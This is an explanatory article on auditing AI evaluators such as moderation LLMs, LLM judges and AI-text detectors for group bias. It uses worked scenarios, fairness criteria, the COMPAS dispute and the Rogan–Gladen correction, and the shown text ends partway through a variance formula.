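# Telling real group differences from evaluator bias in audits of AI judgments

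## Why a gap in flag rates does not reveal its cause

AI models now judge very large amounts of content, moderating social media posts, checking factual statements and scoring written work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a large language model (LLM) to label policy violations in a daily sample of posts. People who audit such systems often begin by comparing groups. If the model marks one group's posts as rule-breaking more often than another's, that group may break the rule more often, the model may judge its posts more harshly, or the platform may examine more of its posts. Methods for separating these explanations come from epidemiology, economics and research on fairness in machine learning.

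Suppose a platform's moderation model reads 10,000 posts from group A and 10,000 from group B, and flags 1,350 of A's posts and 2,200 of B's. The model is the *evaluator*, meaning the person, panel or system that decides whether an item breaks the rule. The *flag rate*, the share of a group's items that the evaluator marks as breaking the rule, is 13.5% for A and 22% for B. A critic of the platform will attribute the gap to bias, while a defender will say that B's members break the rule more. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviews research on a dispute of this form, the American argument over the moderation of conservative posts. Both explanations fit the numbers exactly, and a little algebra shows why.

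### The flag-rate equation

The quantity that the critic and the defender disagree about is the *base rate*, the share of a group's items that really break the rule. Nobody observes it directly. What the evaluator does with those items depends on two more rates. Its *sensitivity* is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of permitted items that it flags. (Medical texts usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

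Take a group with 10,000 posts and a base rate of 10%. A thousand posts break the rule, and an evaluator with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. The other 9,000 are permitted, and with a false positive rate of 5% it flags 450 of those too. That makes 1,350 flags, or 13.5%. In general:

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this equation for disease tests, with infection in place of rule-breaking. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain it in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to AI judges, with the warning that the raw rate is a sound estimate of the true rate only if the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge's raw rate can still match the true rate by chance, when it makes as many false flags as misses.

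*Precision*, the share of flagged items that really break the rule, equals sensitivity × base rate divided by the flag rate. It can be low even when a test is fairly accurate. Lewis and Torgerson work through the example of a herd of English cattle in which about 1% of the animals have tuberculosis. A blood test detects 90.9% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, but because healthy animals far outnumber infected ones, an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected.

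In moderation, where violations are often rare, a small difference in false positive rates can produce a large gap in flag rates. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one post in a thousand breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags false. If two groups both have that base rate and 90% sensitivity, but the false positive rate is 0.1% for one and 0.2% for the other, their flag rates are about 0.19% and 0.29%. The second group is flagged about 50% more often because of a difference in errors that few audits would be large enough to detect. At a base rate of 10%, the same difference would produce flag rates of 9.09% and 9.18%.

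### Three scenarios

In scenario 1, the groups behave differently, with base rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B. The evaluator has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate for both. In scenario 2, both groups have a base rate of 10% and sensitivity is still 90% for both, but the false positive rate is 5% for A and 14.4% for B. In both scenarios, the evaluator flags 13.5% of A and 22% of B.

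Scenario 3 keeps the base rates of scenario 1 and the 5% false positive rate, but the evaluator catches only 47.5% of B's violations, so it flags both groups at a rate of 13.5%.

| Scenario and group | Rule-breaking posts | Of these, flagged | Permitted posts | Of these, flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all scenarios | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 450 | 13.5% | 67% |
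| Group B, scenario 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 400 | 22% | 82% |
| Group B, scenario 2 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | about 1,300 | 22% | 41% |
| Group B, scenario 3 | 2,000 | 950 | 8,000 | 400 | 13.5% | 70% |

Scenarios 1 and 2 affect the people posting very differently. In scenario 2, the evaluator wrongly flags about 1,300 of B's permitted posts and only 450 of A's. In scenario 1, it wrongly flags slightly fewer of B's than of A's. A platform that responded to the gap by being more lenient with B would correct an injustice in scenario 2 but leave real violations up in scenario 1.

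An overall accuracy figure would not reveal scenario 2, because the evaluator still judges about 90% of the 20,000 posts correctly. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar pattern in an automatic scorer that looked for invented facts in chatbot answers. The groups were six ways of wording the prompt. The scorer had a high F1, a common summary of accuracy (0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one wording to 33.3% under another. With 48 answers per wording, the audit was too small to establish that the underlying rates differed.

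Crayton also gives a formula for the error in a measured gap. For each group, it subtracts the misses from the false flags, both as shares of all the group's items. The error is B's result minus A's. In scenario 2, the results are 12 points for B and 3.5 for A, so the entire 8.5-point gap is error. In scenario 1, they are 2 points for B and 3.5 for A, so the flag rates differ by 8.5 points when behavior differs by 10. The evaluator in scenario 1 gets the size of the gap wrong even though its error rates are identical for both groups.

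Scenario 3 is the one a dashboard would miss, because the flag rates match even though the evaluator lets through 1,050 of B's 2,000 violations and only 100 of A's 1,000. Equal flag rates are still a popular test of fairness. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, call this test "independence" and point out that equal rates may be neither achievable nor desirable if toxic content is unevenly spread between groups. The evaluator's 47.5% sensitivity for group B is also plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that checked the work of customer-facing AI agents and caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. At that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed rate of false alarms.

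Flag rates can also match because the evaluator barely distinguishes between responses. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), several AI judges scored the same model responses for bias. The ratio between the flag rates for different nationalities was 2.38 with one judge and 4.96 with another, though the second figure is very imprecise (interval 2.35 to 16.17). With two other judges, the ratio was close to 1 because they flagged nearly everything. Since the responses were the same, the differences between these ratios came from the judges.

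### Counting the unknowns

Each group's observed flag rate gives one equation with three unknowns: the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Two groups therefore give two equations with six unknowns. Collecting more posts makes the flag rates more precise but adds no equations, so even a million posts per group would not show whether the gap comes from a real group difference or from evaluator bias.

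An auditor could reduce the unknowns to four by assuming that the evaluator has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for both groups. The flag rates would still not determine the base rates, but the group with the higher flag rate would have the higher base rate, as long as the evaluator is more likely to flag a violation than a permitted post. This conclusion depends on the assumption of equal error rates, which is what the critic disputes. Without that assumption, a gap in flag rates establishes only that the groups differ in at least one of base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate, and equal flag rates do not establish that all three are the same.

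*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves how little a flag rate reveals on its own. An evaluator that flags 22% of posts at random will flag 22% of the violations and 22% of the permitted posts, so its flag rate will be 22% whether nobody breaks the rule or everybody does. A 22% flag rate is therefore compatible with any base rate from 0 to 100%. Assuming that the evaluator does no worse than chance does not narrow this range. Using several models does not help by itself, because models that share training data may also share mistakes.

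A platform probably would not deploy a moderator that flags at random, but this is outside knowledge about the moderator's accuracy, which flag rates alone don't provide. How far it narrows the possible causes of a gap depends on how reliable the knowledge is and whether it holds for both groups.

### What people mean by bias

*Evaluator bias* here means treating items from two groups differently when they break or follow the rule to the same degree. In everyday arguments, people also use "bias" to mean several other things, so they can agree on every number and still disagree about whether they have found bias.

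The broadest of these is *differential error*, an error rate that differs between groups for any reason. Scenarios 2 and 3 both contain it. It can occur even when the evaluator doesn't know anyone's group. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges that read records of what AI agents did without seeing which agent produced them. The judges recognized 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest third of records but only 18 to 48% among the longest. An agent that produces longer records will therefore get less credit for its successes, even if the agents' identities are hidden. (Length may not be the cause of the drop; long records could be harder to judge for other reasons.) Similarly, a moderation model that misreads a dialect would make more errors on its speakers' posts. That would be evaluator bias, since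 equally innocent posts would be treated differently. But *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that if B's permitted posts are closer to the line than A's, error rates will differ even if the evaluator estimates every individual risk correctly and applies the same standard to everyone.

A *double standard* is narrower. The evaluator requires more evidence to flag one group's posts than another's. It might flag A's posts when it is at least 50% sure of a violation and B's when it is 30% sure. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates whether each LLM that labels hate speech has a higher or lower "hate threshold" for comments about a particular group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four models sentences that were identical except for the group they named. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points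 more often than the same statements about six other groups, and it tended to justify these misses by describing the statements as personal dislike. That looks like a double standard, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In both studies the groups are the targets of the text, whereas in the running example they write the posts.

An evaluator can also apply a single threshold but use *group identity as evidence*. With scenario 1's base rates, the odds that a post is a violation start at 1 to 9 for authors in A and 1 to 4 for authors in B. If an ambiguous post uses wording that is six times as common among violations as among permitted posts, the probability of a violation rises to 40% for an author in A and 60% for an author in B. An evaluator that flags everything above 50% will therefore flag the post only if it comes from B. Economists call this statistical discrimination,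 which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines at the individual level as drawing different inferences about two people with the same observable signal but different identities. It counts as evaluator bias in the sense used here, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

Deleting the author's name may not prevent evaluator bias. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that LLMs are extremely sensitive to signs of identity in how a user writes. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that first names and dialect changed the labels 19 LLMs gave to otherwise similar texts. These changes mostly followed stereotypes, although the models favored minority names when judging whom to hire.

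Some researchers think an evaluator should not always ignore identity. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women commit fewer new violent crimes than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that leaves out sex overstates the danger women pose. That argument only partly applies to moderation, because a moderator can read the whole post and is not predicting anything. But the meaning of a post sometimes depends on who wrote it. For example, a slur can be an attack when an outsider uses it and a term of pride within the community that reclaimed it.

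Reclaimed slurs also show how *a rule whose definition falls more heavily on one group* can produce a gap. If the policy bans every use of a slur, community members who use it among themselves do break the rule, and an evaluator could apply the policy without error and still flag them more. Their base rate of violations is higher because of how the policy is worded. Scenario 1 could describe this situation, and improving the evaluator would not change it. The wording matters more as platforms turn to LLMs that apply policies written in plain language, the setting that Chance and Chang (2026) study in *Policy Over Purpose*. None of the systems they audited reliably agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

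American law calls this kind of burden "disparate impact" when nothing justifies it. Corbett-Davies and Goel trace the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule was the same for everyone, but it shut out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The Court held it illegal regardless of the company's intent.

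Unequal scrutiny can add to any of these causes. A platform that examines more of group B's posts will find more violations among them, even if both groups behave the same way and the evaluator treats them equally.

To tell the scenarios apart, an auditor needs information beyond the flag rates. The most direct kind is a set of *reference labels*, judgments that the audit treats as correct, for a sample of each group's posts that includes posts the evaluator passed. Error rates measured elsewhere can replace these labels if they hold for both groups. An auditor can also compare posts that are alike in measured respects, check later whether flags were correct, or change a post's apparent group while keeping the rest of it fixed. Records of how posts reached the evaluator can help identify unequal scrutiny. All of these methods rely on assumptions, but some need little data. With trustworthy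 labels for 500 permitted posts from each group, an auditor should find about 25 false flags in each group under scenario 1, and about 25 for A and 72 for B under scenario 2.

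## Comparing error rates between groups

Comparing the evaluator's decisions with reference labels on a sample of each group's posts gives four counts: violations it flagged, violations it missed, permitted posts it flagged and permitted posts it passed. Each group's base rate, sensitivity, false positive rate and precision are ratios of these counts. We assume for now that the labels are right, although biased labels can create or hide a gap between groups.

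Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately can distort estimates of error rates. Suppose an auditor labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged posts from group A in scenario 1. About 333 of the flagged posts and 6 of the unflagged ones will be violations. The raw counts give the correct precision of 67%, but they give a sensitivity of 98% instead of 90% and a false positive rate of 25% instead of 5%. Flagged posts make up half of the sample but only 13.5% of the group's posts, so the auditor has to weight each half of the sample by its share of the group's posts.

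A simple random sample avoids this problem but contains few violations. A sample of 1,000 of A's posts would include about 100 violations, so the margin of error on sensitivity would be roughly 6 percentage points.

### Four fairness criteria

Researchers have turned these ratios into formal definitions of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires equal flag rates, which even a perfect evaluator will not produce if base rates differ. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats a second objection, that an evaluator can satisfy demographic parity while judging one group carefully and the other carelessly, as long as it flags both at the same rate.

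An alternative criterion, *equalized odds*, requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups. A perfect evaluator always meets it, even when base rates differ. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, compares error rates only among people who deserve the good outcome. In moderation, those are people whose posts the rules allow, so it requires only equal false positive rates.

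*Predictive parity* requires equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. *Calibration*, which applies to evaluators that give scores, requires that among posts with the same score, the same share break the rule in both groups. A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity. If most of group A's flagged posts have a 60% chance of being violations and most of group B's have a 90% chance, precision will differ even if the scores are calibrated.

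The three scenarios give different results on the criteria that apply to yes-or-no flags:

| Criterion | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails (13.5% for A, 22% for B) | Fails (13.5%, 22%) | Holds (13.5% for both) |
| Equalized odds | Holds (90% sensitivity, 5% false positives for both) | Fails (false positives 5%, 14.4%) | Fails (sensitivity 90%, 47.5%) |
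| Predictive parity | Fails (66.7%, 81.8%) | Fails (66.7%, 40.9%) | Nearly holds (66.7%, 70.4%) |

Scenario 3 comes closest to passing two of the three tests, even though the evaluator misses more than half of B's violations there.

### Why the criteria conflict

The evaluator in scenario 1 makes errors at the same rates for both groups, yet its flags are more reliable for B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that explains this:

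false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

The false positive rate can be calculated from sensitivity, precision and the base rate. Multiplying sensitivity by the base rate gives the correct flags as a share of all posts. Multiplying that share by (1 − precision) / precision, the number of false flags per correct flag, gives the false flags as a share of all posts. Dividing this by the share of posts that are permitted gives the false positive rate.

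In scenario 1, the identity gives 1/9 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 5% for group A and 1/4 × 2/9 × 0.9 = 5% for group B. Group B has more violations per permitted post, so if the error rates are equal, a larger share of its flags is correct.

Suppose the platform wants B's precision to match A's 66.7%. If sensitivity stays at 90%, B's false positive rate must rise to 11.25%, which means 900 wrongly flagged posts instead of 400. If the false positive rate stays at 5%, sensitivity must fall to 40%, and the evaluator will miss 1,200 of B's 2,000 violations. Either change would equalize precision by making the error rates unequal. When base rates differ, an evaluator that wrongly flags some posts and catches some violations cannot have equal precision, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups at once.

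*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have the same base rate or the evaluator predicts perfectly. In moderation terms, the conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' violations, and equal average scores for their permitted posts.

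A small calculation shows why the conflict arises. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, so A must average 0.10 and B 0.20. Suppose violations score 0.7 on average in both groups. In A, violations contribute 0.07 to the group average, and the other 0.03 must come from permitted posts. Those posts make up 90% of the group, so they average 0.033. In B, violations contribute 0.14 and permitted posts 0.06. Permitted posts make up 80% of B, so they average 0.075, more than twice the average in A. The difference disappears only if every violation scores 1 and every permitted post scores 0.

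Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both results grew out of an argument about American criminal courts. COMPAS is a commercial program, made by the company Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a prediction of it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind this table:

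| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, scored above 4 | 805 (44.8%) | 349 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, scored above 4 | 1,369 (72.0%) | 505 (52.3%) |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasized differences in error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score above 4. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

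Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued for predictive parity, and the last row of the table shows that precision was similar. It also argued for "accuracy equity", meaning that the score ranks defendants about equally well within each race. On ProPublica's figures, the score correctly ordered 62.5% of pairs of white defendants and 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants.

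Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used calibration as their standard in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among defendants rated low risk, they found that 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants were re-arrested. The rates were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They also criticized ProPublica for merging the medium and high categories, but that choice does not explain the gap in error rates. Chouldechova also found large differences at a cutoff of 7, and when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

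Chouldechova's identity reconciles the two sets of numbers. Because precision was similar but the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, some difference in error rates was unavoidable. If the white defendants had had the same precision and sensitivity as the Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, compared with 45% for the Black defendants. The identity does not determine whether a court should prefer equal precision to equal error rates. Both sides also treated re-arrest as reoffending, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses.

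According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error also left too many reoffenders in the dataset, raising the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted precision but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. Oversampling flagged posts, as in the example at the start, distorts those two rates but hardly changes precision.

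COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that among people with a score of 7, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. They also explain that calibration is weak protection against discrimination. For example, a bank could rate loan applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each neighborhood default equally often, the ratings are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in neighborhoods with many defaults.

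### One rule, unequal false positive rates

Suppose a platform's posts are either clearly fine or borderline. Borderline posts break the rule 60% of the time in both group A and group B, and the evaluator can't tell which ones do. It flags all the borderline posts and no others. The groups differ only in that 10% of A's posts are borderline, compared with 30% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
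| Borderline posts, all flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Violations among them | 600 | 1,800 |
| Permitted posts among them | 400 | 1,200 |
| All permitted posts | 9,400 | 8,200 |
| False positive rate | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

B's false positive rate is more than three times A's because a larger share of B's permitted posts resemble violations. The evaluator applies the same rule to everyone and would treat any post the same way if its author belonged to the other group.

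Borderline posts are a large problem in real moderation. Among the 0.5% of tweets that hate speech detectors scored highest, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that an average of 38% across languages were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group.

Economists call this mismatch between error rates and thresholds infra-marginality, and Corbett-Davies and Goel show that it also affects comparisons of precision. The false positive rate can change even when the borderline posts stay the same. If B's members added 10,000 holiday photos that nobody could mistake for violations, their false positive rate would drop from 14.6% to 6.6%, even though the same 1,200 authors would be wrongly flagged.

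The false positive rates here are close to those in scenario 2, but we can distinguish the two cases by precision, which was much lower for B in scenario 2. But even scenario 2's figures do not prove a double standard. A model that requires less evidence to flag B's posts could produce them, but so could a model that flags every post with more than a 30% chance of being a violation, if it had weaker evidence about B's posts. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Processes that people might judge very differently can produce the same joint distribution of group, decision and true label, so no test that uses only those three variables can distinguish them.

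Equalizing false positive rates can itself require a double standard. To bring B's rate down to 4.3%, the evaluator could flag only about 29% of B's borderline posts. It would then leave up roughly 1,280 of B's 1,800 violations while still catching all of A's. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated a similar effect for violent re-arrest in Broward County. If 25% were the right risk threshold for detaining a defendant, the best way to equalize false positive rates would use thresholds of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. One could also equalize the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the scores ranked them barely better than chance.

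None of this helps a person whose permitted post is removed. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that innocent people in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." Chouldechova measures the burden by multiplying the penalty by the difference between groups in the chance of receiving it. If every flag brings a ten-day suspension, a permitted post leads to 1.5 days of suspension on average in group B and 0.4 days in group A. Someone in group B may reasonably object to that difference, even though it comes from applying a single rule to both groups.

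Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives decision makers an incentive to gather better evidence, because it places the burden of uncertainty on them. Suppose the evaluator learned to split borderline posts into a larger set, in which 90% break the rule, and a smaller set, in which 20% do, and flagged only the larger set. It would still catch 86% of violations, and the false positive rates would fall to 0.6% for A and 2.1% for B. The gap would shrink from about 10 points to 1.5, although B's rate would still be more than three times A's.

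Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that false positive rates are a poor measure of a group's welfare, since the same community may also benefit from enforcement. If B's violating posts mostly hurt other members of B, leaving more of those posts up does not help the group. How far this applies to a platform depends on whom the posts target. In any case, if the labels are sound, a gap in false positive rates is good evidence of an unequal burden but weak evidence of a double standard.

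### Recent audits of AI evaluators

The mix of items in a benchmark can create the same kind of gap. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four LLMs on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases with human-validated labels. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and one minus the false positive rate) above 0.95. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false flags on statements about Black people were for reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that appear in the same form for all seven groups, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

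Most of the gap came from the kinds of statements in the test. The errors still affect people who use reclaimed slurs, and a platform where such language is common would have the same problem in its real traffic.

Commercial moderation services can remove too much content about a group and also miss hate against it. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries from four datasets to five services. The services too often removed counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

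Programs that detect AI-written text are easier to audit, because an auditor can choose essays that a person certainly wrote. The base rate of AI-written text is then zero, so every flag is an error. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that one of the seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

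However, the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that subject matter, disciplinary conventions and personal habits can also raise detector scores, and compares the same academic documents before and after professional editing to isolate the effect of language. The original experiment offers some evidence that wording matters. False flags fell significantly when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays.

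Text length may matter too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its AI detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. This is a vendor's finding about its own product, but it suggests that a gap measured on short essays may not hold for long ones.

The detector's settings can also change the result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on application essays that students had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, had very low false positive rates when only a verdict of "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. The gap between groups at one setting is therefore weak evidence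 of the gap at another.

When an AI judges a subjective quality, the groups being compared may be the people whose opinions serve as the reference. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, compared LLM ratings of Reddit comments with ratings by people of different ages. GPT-5.2's estimates of average offensiveness were off by about 14 to 20 percentage points across age groups, depending on the prompt. For raters aged 50 and over, the error exceeded 24 points with every prompt. The same model can look considerably more or less accurate depending on whose ratings it is compared with.

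## Correcting flag rates for the evaluator's errors

When an auditor knows the evaluator's sensitivity and false positive rate for a group, the base rate is the only unknown left in the flag-rate equation. The auditor can solve for it to convert the flag rates, 13.5% for A and 22% for B, into estimates of how often each group breaks the rule, as judged by the reference labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

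We can rewrite the flag-rate equation so that the base rate appears only once:

flag rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × base rate

A group with no violations at all would still have a flag rate equal to the false positive rate. Each extra percentage point of violations then adds a little less than one point to the flag rate. Rearranging gives:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

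Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In scenario 1, it gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10% for group A and (22 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 20% for group B. In scenario 2, B's false positive rate is 14.4%, so its corrected rate is (22 − 14.4) / (90 − 14.4) = 10%, the same as A's. The flag rates are the same in both scenarios, but the corrected rates show a real group difference only in scenario 1.

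The correction works only with separate error rates for each group. An auditor with few labels might pool the groups and estimate a single false positive rate. In scenario 2, the evaluator wrongly flags 450 of A's permitted posts and 1,300 of B's. That is 1,750 out of 18,000, a pooled rate of 9.7%. Using this rate for both groups gives corrected base rates of about 4.7% for A and 15.3% for B. Their average is right, but B appears to break the rule about three times as often as A, when the true rate is 10% for both.

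The gap has also grown, from 8.5 points in the raw flag rates to 10.6. A pooled correction widens any gap when the evaluator is imperfect. It assumes the same error rates for both groups, so the false positive rate cancels out when we subtract one corrected base rate from the other. The corrected gap is the raw gap divided by (sensitivity − false positive rate), and this divisor is below 1. Because the correction assumes equal error rates, it cannot reveal evaluator bias.

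An evaluator's error rates are sometimes similar across groups. Mehrotra and colleagues compared LLM labels with those of individual human annotators in three datasets. In two, the LLM's error rate did not differ reliably between demographic groups. In the third, the LLM disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and with 23 to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. An auditor can't tell whether error rates differ without measuring them for each group.

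### How errors distort a gap

Crayton's formula for the error in a measured gap follows from the flag-rate equation. Subtracting the base rate from both sides gives the evaluator's *signed bias* for a group, the difference between the group's flag rate and base rate:

signed bias = false positive rate × (1 − base rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × base rate

Each group's measured flag rate is its true base rate plus the evaluator's bias for that group, which can be positive or negative. The measured gap between two groups is therefore the true gap plus the difference between their biases.

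If the evaluator's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap simplifies to (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true gap. In scenario 1, this is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points. The measured gap is smaller than the true gap because B has more violations for the evaluator to miss and fewer permitted posts for it to flag by mistake. Equal error rates shrink a gap but cannot reverse it, as long as the evaluator does better than chance.

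Unequal errors can distort an estimate more than random ones, even when there are fewer of them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which annotators recorded adverse events and the drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but each undercounted events in one arm of the trial. One produced an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look safer than it was, and the other produced an estimate of 1.43.

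Crayton's study of prompt wordings found a similar distortion in real model outputs. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer marked their answers. The scorer had a high F1, but its false positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%.

To find out whether such errors changed a conclusion, Crayton had another model, Mistral Large 3, label the answers to 300 matched pairs of prompts. According to the automatic scorer, a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With Mistral's reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8). The scorer had inflated the difference by 7 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

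Crayton tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on a different comparison, in which the follow-up prompt also insisted that the invented thing existed. The raw difference was 11.3 points, and the difference based on the reference labels was 7.0. The corrected estimate was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. The correction used error rates from only 48 answers per prompt.

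Both comparisons measure how much one AI system agrees with another, because Crayton collected no human labels. With a second reference model, the result for the earlier comparison was also 2.3 points, but the result for the later one was 10.7 instead of 7.0.

### When violations are rare

Pinterest uses its daily sample to measure the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. According to Dobi and colleagues, the sampling favors posts with many views and posts that existing safety models rate as risky. In three policy areas, favoring risky posts made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. The system then weights each post according to its chance of selection, so the result reflects what users saw.

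For rare violations, false positives matter far more than misses, because misses can lower the flag rate by at most the base rate, while false positives can raise it by many times that. Dividing the signed bias by the base rate shows the size of the effect. At a base rate of 0.1%, an LLM with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% overstates the violation rate by 90%. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would still overstate the rate by 50%. If its false positive rate rose to 0.2% instead, the overstatement would be 190%.

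Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity acceptable. When the measured rate rises suddenly, its staff relabel the same posts and send the most influential ones to policy experts before accepting that the rise is real.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the LLM's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. One reason not to always correct is that the correction requires a very precise estimate of the false positive rate.

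Suppose the base rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1% and sensitivity is 90%, so the flag rate is 0.19%. An auditor who labels 1,000 permitted posts should expect one false flag. There is a 37% chance of finding none, in which case the corrected base rate is 0.21%, about double the true rate. If the auditor finds two false flags, the corrected base rate is slightly below zero. The auditor needs to label many more permitted posts, since labeling more violations would not reduce this error.

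Pinterest's experts typically find that the LLM's false positives are borderline material rather than harmless posts. If this holds elsewhere, a platform-wide false positive rate would give the wrong correction for a group that posts more borderline material than others.

### Margins of error for LLM judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn the Rogan–Gladen correction into a procedure for LLM judges. People label a sample that the judge has also labeled. The auditor estimates sensitivity from the violations in that sample and the false positive rate from the permitted items, and puts both into the formula. The margin of error then has to reflect three sources of uncertainty, which add up in the variance of the corrected base rate:

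variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − b)² × p(1 − p)/m₀ + b² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − p)²

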